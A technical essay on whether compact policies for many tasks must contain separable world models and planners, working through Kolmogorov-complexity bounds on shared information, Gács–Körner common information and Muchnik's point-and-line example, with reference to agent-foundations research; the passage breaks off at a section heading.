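# Shared information and separable parts in compact policies for many tasks

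## The question and the terms it needs

A policy is a program or a neural network that takes a task and observations and returns actions. A policy for a thousand tasks can be far shorter than a thousand separate programs if the tasks have enough in common. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that tries to define agents mathematically, want to know what this shortness implies about a policy's internal structure. A short policy for many tasks may have to contain separable parts that it reuses across tasks, such as a world model (a component that represents how the environment responds to actions) or a planner (a component that takes a goal and returns a course of action for it). Alternatively, its behaviours on different tasks may share a great deal of information that no single part of the policy contains.

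Two hypothetical programs give directions in a town with 1,000 junctions and 2,000 streets. Each task is a destination, each observation is the junction where the traveller stands, and each action is the street to take next. The first program stores a list of the streets and a route-finding routine, and it runs the same routine on the same list for every destination. The list takes about 40,000 bits, at 20 bits per street. The second program stores only a table, which gives the next turn for each of the 999,000 pairs of junction and destination. A typical junction has four streets, so each turn takes two bits and the whole table takes about two million. An engineer filled the table by running the first program on every pair.

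The two programs give the same directions on every trip until the council closes a street. Deleting one entry from the first program's list then corrects every route that used the street. In the table, every row that sent travellers that way is now wrong, and nothing marks which rows those are.

### From behaviour to structure

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in a 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture (as reported in Altair et al., 2024, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*). John Wentworth (johnswentworth) gave the problem its usual name and stated it more precisely in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He starts with a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states. He hopes to show that such a system very likely has an internal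 world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows or the selection on it becomes stronger. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof.

Alex Altair's team worked on the problem in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Their working picture of agent structure has three parts: a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values that ranks those outcomes. They imagine running each of a large class of policies in each of a large class of environments and discarding the policies that perform badly. Then they ask whether the remaining policies have any of the three parts.

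The environments have to be varied, or the filter lets through uninteresting policies. If they are all mazes without loops, the rule "keep to the left wall" solves every one. Varied environments do not rule out lookup tables, however. For any policy that performs well over a finite time, a table listing the policy's action for each possible history of observations performs exactly as well but has almost no structure.

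Altair and colleagues therefore put an upper bound on description length, the number of bits it takes to write the policy down. A table needs a row for every observation history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time, so any fixed bound eventually excludes it. If a compressed version of the same behaviour fits under the bound, it is still allowed, and the structure that makes the compression possible is then the structure of the policy. In the town, a bound of 100,000 bits would exclude the table but allow the list of streets with its route-finder. Hardly any ten-line program performs well, so the team sets the bound no lower than the length of some policy that is an agent. They would like a function that takes a policy's length, running time and performance and returns the least amount of agent structure the policy can have. They say this is not yet even a conjecture,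 because most of the objects in it lack definitions.

Alfred Harwood, a member of that team, quantified the case against tables in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). He considers a black box that an observer has tested on 100 strings of a billion bits each, with outputs as long as the inputs. A table that stores all of this takes at least 200 billion bits, whereas a program that computes the function stays the same length however many strings the observer tries. A table could be shorter if it stored short codewords and decoded them, so Harwood also derives a minimum length that holds for any such encoding. If there are N different inputs and outputs in total, the codewords alone take N log₂ N bits. For 1,000 inputs with 1,000 different outputs, this is about 22,000 bits, so a box that answers them all correctly with a shorter program is not a lookup table.

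The bound excludes a pure lookup table but leaves open what the box contains instead, so it is far from establishing that the box contains a planner. Harwood's exchanges with commenters show how many possibilities remain. For example, a program can reduce a number modulo 10 and then look up the square of the remainder in a ten-row table. This program is short and correct on every input, but it is still partly a table.

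These researchers care about structure because they can use it to predict how a system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair and Harwood's research group, Dovetail, if the conjecture is mostly true, an observer could put a bound on how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, systems can perform reliably across many environments without having an agent's internal structure, and the group expects such systems to be less dangerous.

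### Why a short policy might contain a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential argument for expecting search inside compact policies. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search.

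Their argument starts from the observation that some tasks demand very complex behaviour, while training processes generally favour less complex policies. A policy that memorises the right output for each input has to store every detail, whereas a policy that searches only has to store how to search and works out the details when it runs. In their example, a list of every turn through one long maze has a high description length, while a general algorithm for solving any maze is fairly short. A training process that selected for short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze. At the other extreme, a tabular model that learns each output independently can never be an optimizer.

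A small model in the same paper concerns variety. Suppose an environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization (one bit halves the set of candidates). It spends f(x) bits on building a policy that can itself do x bits of optimization at run time, and it spreads the rest evenly over the instances as fixed tuning. Each instance then receives

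(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training should choose the x that makes this largest. If every bit of run-time search costs ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x, the sum falls as x grows when N is below ten and rises when N is above ten. With few instances it pays to tune; with many it pays to search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of those assumptions bears directly on shared structure. Because each instance needs a completely distinct policy, a rule of thumb that helps in half of them cannot occur in the model at all. Yet a stock of shared rules of thumb is the obvious rival to a planner.

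The paper uses "mesa-optimizer", its term for a learned optimizer, to mean a network that implements some optimization process, wherever in the network that process takes place. It warns against taking the term to mean a subsystem or subagent within the network.

Wentworth's version does concern parts. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The definition leaves open how the process finds the plan, and Wentworth argues that it need not generate candidates and reject the bad ones. The key property is that the process can be given a new goal. A route-finder with this property can call itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it looks for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same problem with different endpoints, and code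 that accepts any endpoints is more compact than separate code for each leg.

Efficient search needs heuristics, and Wentworth argues that these tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, preferring roads that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination helps with most road trips. A policy that faces many goals in one environment can therefore reuse the same heuristics instead of storing a separate set for each goal. Wentworth concludes that selection for compactness favours a few general pieces over many specialised ones, and he thinks it relatively likely that trained systems contain a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective.

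The cases from information theory, evolved circuits and trained networks can test this claim. It has two steps, and either may fail. The first is that training favours short descriptions. Ivan Vendrov disputed this in a comment on the post, arguing that gradient descent with weight decay reduces the size of the weights, not the length of the program. The second is that a short description keeps its general pieces separate from one another. The maze argument supports the view that a short policy will search, but it doesn't show whether the code that searches and the data about the maze are in different places.

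### Description length and shared information

We need a measure of the information in each of two behaviours before we can say that they share any. A task behaviour is the full record of what a policy does on one task, written as a string of bits. In the town, the behaviour for the destination "station" is a list of 999 turns, one for each other junction. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, interprets K(x) as the amount of information in x and K(y|x) as the amount in y that is absent from x.

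The shared information of two strings, which the literature calls algorithmic mutual information, is the number of bits one saves by describing them together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

Shen's easiest example uses a string of 1,500 random coin tosses. Let x be the first 1,000 bits and y the last 1,000, so that they overlap in 500. A string of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. So K(x) and K(y) are each about 1,000, the pair takes about 1,500, and the shared information is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,500 = 500 bits, the length of the overlap. Someone who already has x needs only the last 500 bits to produce y, so K(y|x) is also about 500.

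Those figures fit a general law, the symmetry of information, which Kolmogorov and Levin proved:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x) + O(log n),

where n is an upper bound on the length of the strings. It follows that x contains as much information about y as y contains about x, up to the error term. One half of the law is easy, since a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y describes the pair. The other half rests on counting. Suppose the pair has a description of m bits. There are only about 2^m pairs with descriptions that short, and a program can list them. If x occurs in 2^k of those pairs, then anyone who holds x can pick out y by its position among x's partners, at a cost of k bits. And no more than about 2^(m−k) strings can have that many partners, so x's own position among such strings costs only m − k bits. The two costs add up to m.

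O(log n) stands for an error of at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of n. The error arises because a program made by joining two others has to record where the first one ends, which takes about log₂ n bits for a length of up to n. The counting argument needs a similarly small number of bits to state m and k. The logarithm is about 10 for strings of a thousand bits and about 20 for strings of a million, so the error is noticeable in the coin example and negligible for long records. A variant of K allows only programs that mark their own end, and it differs from the plain variant by at most O(log n).

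A further error comes from the choice of programming language. K(x) is defined relative to a language, and a string with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another. Putting an interpreter for language A, written in language B, in front of any program in A lets that program run in B, so complexity in B exceeds complexity in A by at most the interpreter's length. That length is the same for every string, so it is treated as a constant, written O(1). For short strings, this constant can be much larger than the other terms.

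Measures of shared information are much better suited to detecting a world model than to detecting a planner. A route-finding algorithm has a fixed length, however large the town, while the list of streets grows with the town. In a large town, nearly all the information that the behaviours share is therefore about streets, and the planner's contribution falls within the O(1) term. One could even choose a language in which "find a route" is a single built-in instruction.

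### Three claims that run together

Arguments about compact policies tend to slide between three claims.

The weakest of them is that the behaviours share information, meaning that I(x:y) is large for the records x and y of two tasks. This claim concerns the records alone. It holds in the town because turns towards the station and turns towards the hospital both depend on where the streets run. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives a recent result on how many bits an optimal policy conveys about its environment. That result also concerns what the policy does.

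A stronger claim is that the behaviours have a common part, meaning a string that one can compute from either record with almost no extra help. The empty string always qualifies, so the claim is interesting only when the common part contains about as many bits as the records share. In the coin example, the common part is the 500 bits that end x and begin y. A program that cuts them out of either record needs little more than the number 500, which takes nine bits. Some pairs of strings share information but have no common part of that size, as Gács and Körner found in Shannon's setting and Andrej Muchnik later found for Kolmogorov complexity. Like the weaker claim, this one is about behaviour, not the program that produced it.

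The third claim is about implementation. It says that one delimited piece of the program causally affects behaviour in several tasks. The two direction-givers show how this claim differs from the others. They behave identically, so the information their behaviours share and any common part are the same for both programs, but only the first program has a piece that one can edit once to change every route.

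Explaining that difference requires a definition of a piece. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* gives one for the search process. The process takes in a problem or goal and returns a plan, and these summarise its entire interaction with the rest of the system. Wentworth states the condition in terms of a Markov blanket, a set of variables separating the inside of a component from everything outside it. Once their values are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. For the route-finder, this means that anyone who knows the request and the returned route would learn nothing more about the rest of the program from the routine's scratch memory. The condition is statistical, so an occasional random disturbance does not break it. Wentworth's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a brain's world model, which crosses the boundary but carries no signal.

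Wentworth's world model is a data structure behind an interface of the same sort, though he is less sure what passes through it. Observations go in, and the search process sends it queries, whose form he calls a wide-open question. Goals probably contain pointers into it, as "the station" points to an entry in the list of streets. Because of the queries, the search process exchanges more with the rest of the program than a goal and a plan, as a route-finder does when it reads a map. If the queries and their answers also belong to the blanket, the interface could become quite wide, and Wentworth doesn't say how wide it can be before "module" stops applying.

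He does not count a result as progress if it establishes only behavioural equivalence. This excludes the coherence theorems, which show that a system with consistent choices acts as if it maximised expected utility, and the Good Regulator theorem, which on his reading shows only that a successful controller behaves as if it had a model of what it controls. None of these theorems rules out the table of turns. He accepts a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a refutation has to work in all such frameworks, and a counterexample that depends on an unrealistically general environment does not count.

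Alex Flint offered a candidate in the comments on Wentworth's post. The starting point is an agent that first fits a world model to its data and then searches for a plan that does well in that model, using gradient descent (repeated small improvements) for both stages. Flint replaces the two stages with a single loop. The loop takes an initial plan, draws a batch of possible world models, and scores each model by how well it fits the data. It then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in those models, giving more weight to the ones that fit better, and repeats with a fresh batch. The plan should settle where the original agent's plan would, but the memory never contains a world model that represents what the agent has learned.

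A bound on description length does not exclude this program, because its loop looks about as short as the two stages it replaces. However, a reader can still identify the line that draws world models and the line that scores them, which weakens the program as a counterexample. Flint suspected that further scrambling could hide those lines too, but he did not carry it out. He also conceded that his version generally needs more computation than the original, and he thought it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate.

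## A route-finding policy: how much information its behaviours must share

A proof of a few lines shows that a compact policy's behaviours on different tasks share information. It also gives a minimum number of shared bits, provided that each behaviour is complex enough. Nobody has proved that the policy must keep its world model and its planner apart, which is a much harder problem.

### From a short policy to shared information

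Let p be a policy written as a string of bits, and let t₁, …, tₖ be descriptions of k tasks. The behaviour bᵢ is the record of what p does on task tᵢ, with one action for every observation in a fixed order. A short program, the runner, can produce any of these records. It reads p and a task, runs p on each observation in turn, and writes down the actions. The runner stays the same whatever the policy and the task, so someone who already has p needs only the runner and a description of the task to reproduce the record:

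K(bᵢ|p) ≤ K(tᵢ) + O(1).

In a maze, each task is to reach a particular square. Given the policy, even a thousands-of-bits-long record of its behaviour on a task adds no more information than the name of that square.

The runner can also work through all k tasks one after another. A program that contains p, the task descriptions and the runner outputs every record, and the shortest program that does so cannot be longer than this one:

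K(b₁,…,bₖ) ≤ K(p) + ΣK(tᵢ) + O(log n).

Here Σ stands for the sum over all k tasks, and the logarithmic term pays for stating k and marking where each piece ends. Separate descriptions of the records would take ΣK(bᵢ) bits. The difference between the separate and the joint descriptions is the total saving, and the inequality above puts a floor under it:

ΣK(bᵢ) − K(b₁,…,bₖ) ≥ ΣK(bᵢ) − K(p) − ΣK(tᵢ) − O(log n).

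*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) extends mutual information from two strings to many in this way. With two tasks, the total saving is the ordinary mutual information:

I(b₁:b₂) ≥ K(b₁) + K(b₂) − K(p) − K(t₁) − K(t₂) − O(log n).

The error stays small because the proof needs only the easy half of the symmetry of information, the half that joins two programs into one. Shen (2011), in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity*, notes that the logarithmic term in the full law cannot shrink to a constant if programs do not mark their own ends. If they do, joining them takes no extra bits, and the error in the guarantee falls to the length of the runner plus the few bits that state k.

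Shannon's entropy, which measures the average information in the output of a random source, obeys a matching inequality. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, every linear inequality that holds for entropy also holds for Kolmogorov complexity up to a logarithmic term, and vice versa. But entropy would not detect information that records share because of a maze that never changes. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) give a similar example in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. They fix a string c and use each of its bits to set the bias of one coin. They then toss every coin many times to get a sample x, and do the same again to get a sample y. The two samples are statistically independent, so their shared information is zero by Shannon's measure. But someone who has x can work out c and then describe y in fewer bits, so the algorithmic measure is well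 above zero. A fixed maze is like c because it affects every record but never varies.

### An invented maze

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot moves through a maze of 10,000 squares, and a map of the maze takes 10,000 bits. The robot's policy consists of the map and a 2,000-bit solver, 12,000 bits in all. Each task is a destination square, which takes 14 bits to specify because 2¹³ < 10,000 < 2¹⁴. The record for a destination lists the robot's next move from every square.

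Suppose each record has a complexity of 8,000 bits. This can be less than the map's 10,000 bits because the maze has loops, so some passages lie on no route that the robot takes to a given destination, and nobody could reconstruct them from the record.

Two records take 16,000 bits to describe separately. Together they take at most 12,000 + 14 + 14 = 12,028 bits, since the policy and two destinations are enough to produce both. The two records therefore share at least 3,972 bits, about half of what each contains. Ten records take 80,000 bits to describe separately and at most 12,140 together, a saving of at least 67,860 bits.

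| Number of tasks | Separate descriptions (bits) | Joint description, at most (bits) | Total saving, at least (bits) | Complexity each record must exceed for a positive bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,000 | 12,028 | 3,972 | 6,014 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 12,042 | 11,958 | 4,014 |
| 10 | 80,000 | 12,140 | 67,860 | 1,214 |

These figures are approximate. The base-2 logarithm of 12,000 is about 14, so a single error term can be as large as the information needed to specify a destination. The result for two tasks is better given as "about 4,000".

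The last column shows when the bound becomes empty. For the bound to be positive with two tasks, each record must contain more than half the information in the policy, plus its own destination. If each record had a complexity of 5,000 bits, the two would take 10,000 bits separately. This is less than the 12,028 bits of the joint program, so the bound would be negative and the records might share nothing. A longer policy can also make the bound empty. With two records of 8,000 bits each, this happens once the policy reaches 15,972 bits. Adding tasks lowers the complexity each record needs, because the policy's length is divided among more records.

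Many records can have a large total saving even if no two of them share information. Suppose that another 12,000-bit policy stores two random strings, r and s, of 5,000 bits each, along with 2,000 bits of code. Its three tasks are to output r, to output s, and to output their exclusive-or, a string with a 1 wherever r and s differ. Any two of these outputs are independent, but together they determine the third, so the three save 5,000 bits in total, of which the bound guarantees 2,958.

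The complexity of 8,000 had to be an assumption. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) explain in *Information Distance* that a computer can approximate K(x) only from above. It can run more and more programs and keep the shortest one that has output x so far, but it may never learn whether a shorter one, still running, will also output x. The policy's actual length can replace K(p), and the bound stays valid, though weaker. But using the bound also requires knowing that each record's complexity, K(bᵢ), is large, and compressing a record can only show that it is small.

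For a maze drawn at random, a counting argument gets around this problem. Suppose 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different records are equally likely for a given destination. Fewer than 2⁷⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 7,990 bits, so the chance that the record's complexity is below 7,990 bits is less than one in a thousand.

The maze is also convenient because it has a finite number of squares and the record covers all of them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that Kolmogorov complexity is generally a poor fit for machine-learning tasks. Such a task may have infinitely many possible inputs, so there is no single finite string to measure. Some mistakes are also usually acceptable, and getting 90% of answers right may take far less information than getting all of them right.

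The second objection matters even in the maze. Suppose an observer knows only that the robot reaches its destination from 90% of the squares, and that the simplest record good enough for this has a complexity of 5,000. The observer can then use at most 5,000 in the bound, which guarantees no saving for two tasks but still guarantees a saving of 37,860 bits for ten.

Summarising the records, for instance by noting only whether the robot arrived, weakens the guarantee further. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, states that applying a computable function to a string cannot create information about another string. Two summaries can therefore share far less information than the full records do, and we cannot infer how much they share from the bound on the full records.

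### From shared information back to a short policy

Conversely, suppose an observer has ten records with a total saving of 67,860 bits and has never seen the policy. By the definition of the saving, some program of 80,000 − 67,860 = 12,140 bits outputs all ten records. A programmer can turn this program into a policy by adding a 140-bit list of the ten destinations and a short lookup routine. Given a destination and a square, the routine finds the destination on the list, regenerates the records, and returns the move that the matching record gives for that square.

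The result is a policy of 12,280 bits plus the routine. Going from the original policy to shared information and back adds 280 bits and some fixed code. For a finite list of tasks, then, saying that the behaviours have a compact policy is nearly equivalent to saying that they share a lot of information, so someone who already knows that the policy is compact learns very little from the guarantee.

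The policy built from the joint program regenerates all ten records to answer a single question, and it cannot answer questions about an eleventh destination. It may also be too slow to be practical, since Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time.

Running time affects whether a learner benefits from shared information. *One Big Net For Everything* (2018) proposes a single network that learns many tasks, and argues that it can learn faster by reusing earlier solutions. Suppose program p solves one problem, q solves another, and w computes q from p. If w is fast and much shorter than q, a search that favours short, fast programs will generally find w before it finds q from scratch, so the learner solves the second problem sooner by reusing p. A small K(q|p) guarantees that a short w exists, but not that it is fast, and the network still has to learn how to address the useful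 information in its own subroutines.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound depends on the policy only through K(p), so it is the same for any policy with the same K(p) and equally complex records. A second robot might have a simple 2,000-bit maze and a 10,000-bit solver with rules about doors, mud and one-way passages. If its records also had a complexity of 8,000 bits, two of them would again share at least 3,972 bits. The same would be true of two equally complex records from a policy whose 12,000 bits do not divide into a map and a solver.

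The policy for the invented maze is known to consist of a map and a solver, so we can bound how much each contributes to the shared information. Given the map, producing a record takes at most 2,014 more bits, for the solver and a destination. Two records can therefore share at most 2,014 bits beyond the map, so the map accounts for at least 1,958 of the 3,972 bits they are guaranteed to share. The solver could account for anywhere from zero to about 2,000 bits. Because this calculation assumes the division into map and solver, it cannot be evidence that the policy is divided this way.

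Nor does the bound imply that the shared bits form a common part, which Bennett and colleagues warn against confusing with mutual information.

Work on causal inference comes closer to a conclusion about reuse. Janzing and Schölkopf argue that if two objects have significant mutual information, either one influenced the other or something else influenced both. Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, extend this idea to many objects. They prove that, in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, if the total dependence among the objects is large enough, some number of them must all share an ancestor. Their theorem covers algorithmic as well as Shannon information.

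The individual complexities of the ten maze records add up to 80,000 bits. By the theorem, if no seven of the records had a common ancestor, their joint complexity would be at least a sixth of that total, or about 13,333 bits. It is at most 12,140 bits, so at least seven of the records have a common ancestor. This is a kind of pigeonhole argument, because the policy and the destinations supply only 12,140 bits towards a total of 80,000, so the average bit has to contribute to more than six records.

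This does establish a form of reuse if the policy has no description shorter than itself. If an analyst cuts the 12,000 bits of such a policy into twelve slabs of 1,000 bits each, the slabs are independent because the string is incompressible. They can therefore serve as separate causes in the graph, and at least one slab must affect seven or more of the records. However, this holds wherever the analyst cuts, even if one slab contains half of the solver and a corner of the map. The result shows that some stretch of the program is used in several tasks, but not that this stretch is a module with a narrow interface.

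A compressible policy may lack even this much reuse. The town's two-million-bit table of turns has a Kolmogorov complexity of only a little over 40,000 bits, because the engineer's program can regenerate it from the list of streets. Measured by K(p), the table is almost as compact as the program, and the guarantee applies equally to both. Yet the table stores the turns for each destination in separate entries, and no entry is used for more than one destination. Its behaviours have a common ancestor, as the causal theorems require, but that ancestor is the engineer's program, which is no longer present when the table is used. An argument from compactness to internal structure therefore has to limit the policy's uncompressed length, as Altair and colleagues do, rather than K(p) alone.

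Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make a related assumption explicit in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They study how far an agent and its environment can be compressed together, rather than two behaviours of one policy. They model programs as templates with subroutines plugged in. Their theorem on shared subroutines requires the subroutines to be identifiable, meaning that another program can recover what each one does from only the inputs and outputs of the whole. They have to assume this because a template can completely hide a subroutine's contribution. For the maze, the corresponding assumption would be that someone could work out the solver's response to any map from the robot's moves in this maze.

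### A planner inside the constant

All these figures depend on the language the programs are written in. Suppose a new language is the same as the old one except that it has the 2,000-bit solver as a built-in instruction. The policy then takes about 10,000 bits, all for the map. Each record's complexity falls to between 6,000 and 8,000 bits, depending on how much of the solver its shortest description used to contain.

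If every record falls to 6,000 bits, the guarantee for two tasks drops from 3,972 bits to 1,972. The solver was part of the information the records shared, and it no longer counts in the new language. If the records instead stay at 8,000 bits, the robot makes the same moves, but the guarantee rises to 5,972 because only the policy has become shorter.

The effect grows with the number of tasks. Ten separate descriptions include the solver ten times, while the joint description includes it once. The solver therefore accounts for 18,000 bits of the total saving, all of which disappear when it becomes a built-in instruction. For a thousand tasks, the language's contribution would be 999 times the solver's length. Theorems that hold "up to a constant" usually treat the number of strings as fixed, as Janzing and Schölkopf do.

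Janzing and Schölkopf give an example that shows why a short planner is so hard to detect by this measure. Two people each write down 1,000 binary digits and produce the same string. An onlooker would suspect that they had agreed on it beforehand, until someone points out that the string is the beginning of π. A short program generates these digits, so the two strings contain very little information and can share very little, and both people could have arrived at π independently. Similarly, the records of two robots in unrelated mazes might share almost no information even though both robots run the same short search algorithm.

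One response is to fix a language and report the figures for it, but it is then hard to say how many shared bits are enough. Janzing and Schölkopf leave their threshold for dependence unspecified because, for particular strings, it depends heavily on the context.

Another response is to study an endless series of cases in which the shared component eventually grows larger than any constant. Meulemans and colleagues use shared components of ever greater complexity to prove that, whatever reference machine one chooses, some pairs of agents and environments have an arbitrarily large degree of similarity.

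A basic route-finder cannot supply such a series because its length is fixed, but a planner with a growing stock of heuristics could. However, if Wentworth is right that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, most of the bits they add would be information about the maze, and counting shared bits would not distinguish the heuristics from a map.

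## A point and a line: shared information that is not a common part

Two behaviours can share a thousand bits of information even though nobody could compute the same thousand-bit string from each of them separately. Working in probability theory, Gács and Körner discovered this gap and described it in *Common information is far less than mutual information* (Problems of Control and Information Theory, 1973).

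### A coin toss and its noisy copy

Let X be a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be a copy of X that a faulty machine flips 10% of the time. Each has an entropy of one bit. A 10% chance of a flip has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits. X and Y therefore share 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits.

A game from dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for information-theory software, shows what it would take for these bits to form a common part. One player sees only X and the other sees only Y. Without communicating, both must write the same symbol in each round, and the symbol should carry as much information as possible. With the noisy coin, they can only write one fixed symbol, which carries zero bits. A player who sees a 0 knows that the other may be seeing a 0 or a 1, so the other must write the same symbol in both cases. The same reasoning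 applies in the other direction.

We can find the best symbol for any two variables by drawing a grid with a row for each value of one variable and a column for each value of the other, then marking every cell whose combination can occur. Two marked cells are linked if they share a row or column. The linked cells form connected components, which Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, calls blocks. One player cannot distinguish cells in the same row, and the other cannot distinguish cells in the same column, so the symbol must stay the same within a block. It can differ between blocks, so the most informative symbol is the name of the block. The entropy of that name is the Gács–Körner common information of the two variables. For the noisy coin, all four cells belong to one block.

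In an example from dit, two players each see one variable, which takes a value from 0 to 3. Either both see a 2, both see a 3, or each sees a 0 or 1 without knowing which of the two the other has. These three cases are the blocks. If the last case occurs half the time and the others a quarter each, the block's name carries 1.5 bits. When the 0s and 1s are independent, those 1.5 bits are all the information the variables share. If one player's 0 or 1 were instead a copy of the other's, flipped 10% of the time, the variables would share about 1.77 bits, but the common information would still be 1.5 bits. Gács and Körner proved that the shared and common information are equal only if the variables are independent within every block.

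The theorem also covers long runs of tosses with some tolerance for error. If both players write down their first toss, they agree nine times out of ten. But *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) explains that if the chance of disagreement must shrink to zero as the runs grow longer, the players get no more bits per toss than the block's name gives them. Csirmaz proves this by reducing the long run to a variable Z attached to a single toss. Once either X or Y is known, the other adds nothing about Z. The probabilities of Z's values must then be the same across all marked cells in a row and across all marked cells in a column. If there is only one block, they are the same in every marked cell, so Z carries no information about X or Y.

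Common information is also sensitive to noise. If the machine never flips the copy, X and Y have one bit of common information. If it flips the copy once in a thousand tosses, they still share 0.989 bits, but their common information is zero. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes this discontinuity.

### A random point on a random line

The records of a policy's behaviour are individual strings, so applying the result to them requires a version for Kolmogorov complexity. Muchnik gave one in *On common information* (1998). His father, A. A. Muchnik, had asked whether every two strings have a third that "materializes" the information they share, and the son proved that some pairs have none. The easiest example to check comes from geometry. Shen outlines it, and Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues give a full proof in *Upper semi-lattice of binary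 strings*.

The example uses a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide without leaving the set. Arithmetic modulo 5 gives a field with five numbers. A point is a pair of numbers (u, v), and a line is the set of points where v = au + b, so its slope a and intercept b specify it. (Vertical lines are too rare to matter.) Modulo 5, the point (3, 2) lies on the line with slope 2 and intercept 1, because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

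Five of the 25 lines pass through this point, with slopes and intercepts (0, 2), (1, 4), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 0). Knowing the point therefore narrows the line to a fifth of the candidates. But each slope and each intercept occurs once in the list, so knowing the point gives no information about either one alone, only about the relation between them.

Now take a field with 2ⁿ numbers, where n = 1,000, and choose a, b and u at random. Each takes 1,000 bits. The line (a, b) has a complexity of about 2,000 bits, and so does the point (u, au + b). The pair takes about 3,000, because the point's second coordinate follows from the other three numbers. The point and the line therefore share about 1,000 bits.

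Suppose these bits formed a common part, a 1,000-bit string z that one could compute from the point alone or from the line alone. By the symmetry of information, someone who had z would need only 1,000 more bits to specify either the point or the line. A program given z could therefore list all the remaining possibilities, about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines. But the pair takes 3,000 bits, of which z supplies 1,000. The other 2,000 bits must pick out the pair from the cases in which a listed point lies on a listed line, so there must be about 2²⁰⁰⁰ such cases. That is the number of all combinations of a listed point with a listed line, so practically every listed point would have to lie on practically every listed line.

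This is impossible because at most one line passes through two different points. In a table with a row for each point, a column for each line and a mark wherever the point lies on the line, no two rows and two columns have marks at all four crossings. Shen describes this as having no 2 × 2 minors.

A table of this kind with M points and M lines has at most about M√M marks. Let dᵢ be the number of lines through the i-th point. These lines form about dᵢ²/2 pairs. Two lines cross at no more than one point, so each pair is counted at most once, and there are only about M²/2 pairs in total. The sum of the dᵢ² is therefore at most about M². The number of marks is the sum of the dᵢ, which under that limit is largest when they all equal about √M.

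For M = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this is 2¹⁵⁰⁰ marks. The string z and a 1,500-bit number would then specify the pair in 2,500 bits total, but the pair has no description that short, so z cannot exist.

The argument also covers strings that need some help. Suppose z has a complexity of m bits, and someone who has either the point or the line needs p more bits to produce it. Then z leaves 2n + p − m bits of the point unspecified and as many of the line, so M is 2 to that power. Specifying the pair by way of z gives

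3n ≤ m + (3/2)(2n + p − m) + O(log n),

which simplifies to m ≤ 3p + O(log n). If x is the point and y is the line, the theorem that Chernov and colleagues state, which allows different amounts of help on the two sides, is

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y) + O(log n).

With 50 bits of help on each side, this allows a common string of at most about 200 of the 1,000 bits that the point and the line share. The calculation for equal help lowers the limit to about 150 bits. Without help, only the logarithmic error remains.

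If x is the first 2,000 of 3,000 coin tosses and y is the last 2,000, the complexities are the same as for the point and the line, but here the middle 1,000 tosses are a common part. Once those are fixed, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible beginnings and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible endings, and any beginning can go with any ending, so the table has a mark in every cell. The complexities 2n, 2n and 3n therefore don't determine how much shared information one can extract, as Muchnik and Romashchenko point out in *A Random Oracle Does not Help Extract the Mutual Information*.

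In other cases there is no largest common part. Chernov and colleagues construct a string x from pairs of random blocks, for example 1,000 pairs with 1,000 bits in each block. A second string y contains one block from each pair, chosen at random. A short index is enough to find any single block of y in x, so each block is a common part. But finding all of y in x requires knowing which block was chosen from every pair, which takes 1,000 bits. x can be thought of as a library with two versions of every routine, and y as the versions that some task uses. Each routine in y is common to both, but the whole collection is common only if 1,000 bits counts as "almost no extra help" for a million-bit string.

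### Two short programs with different reused pieces

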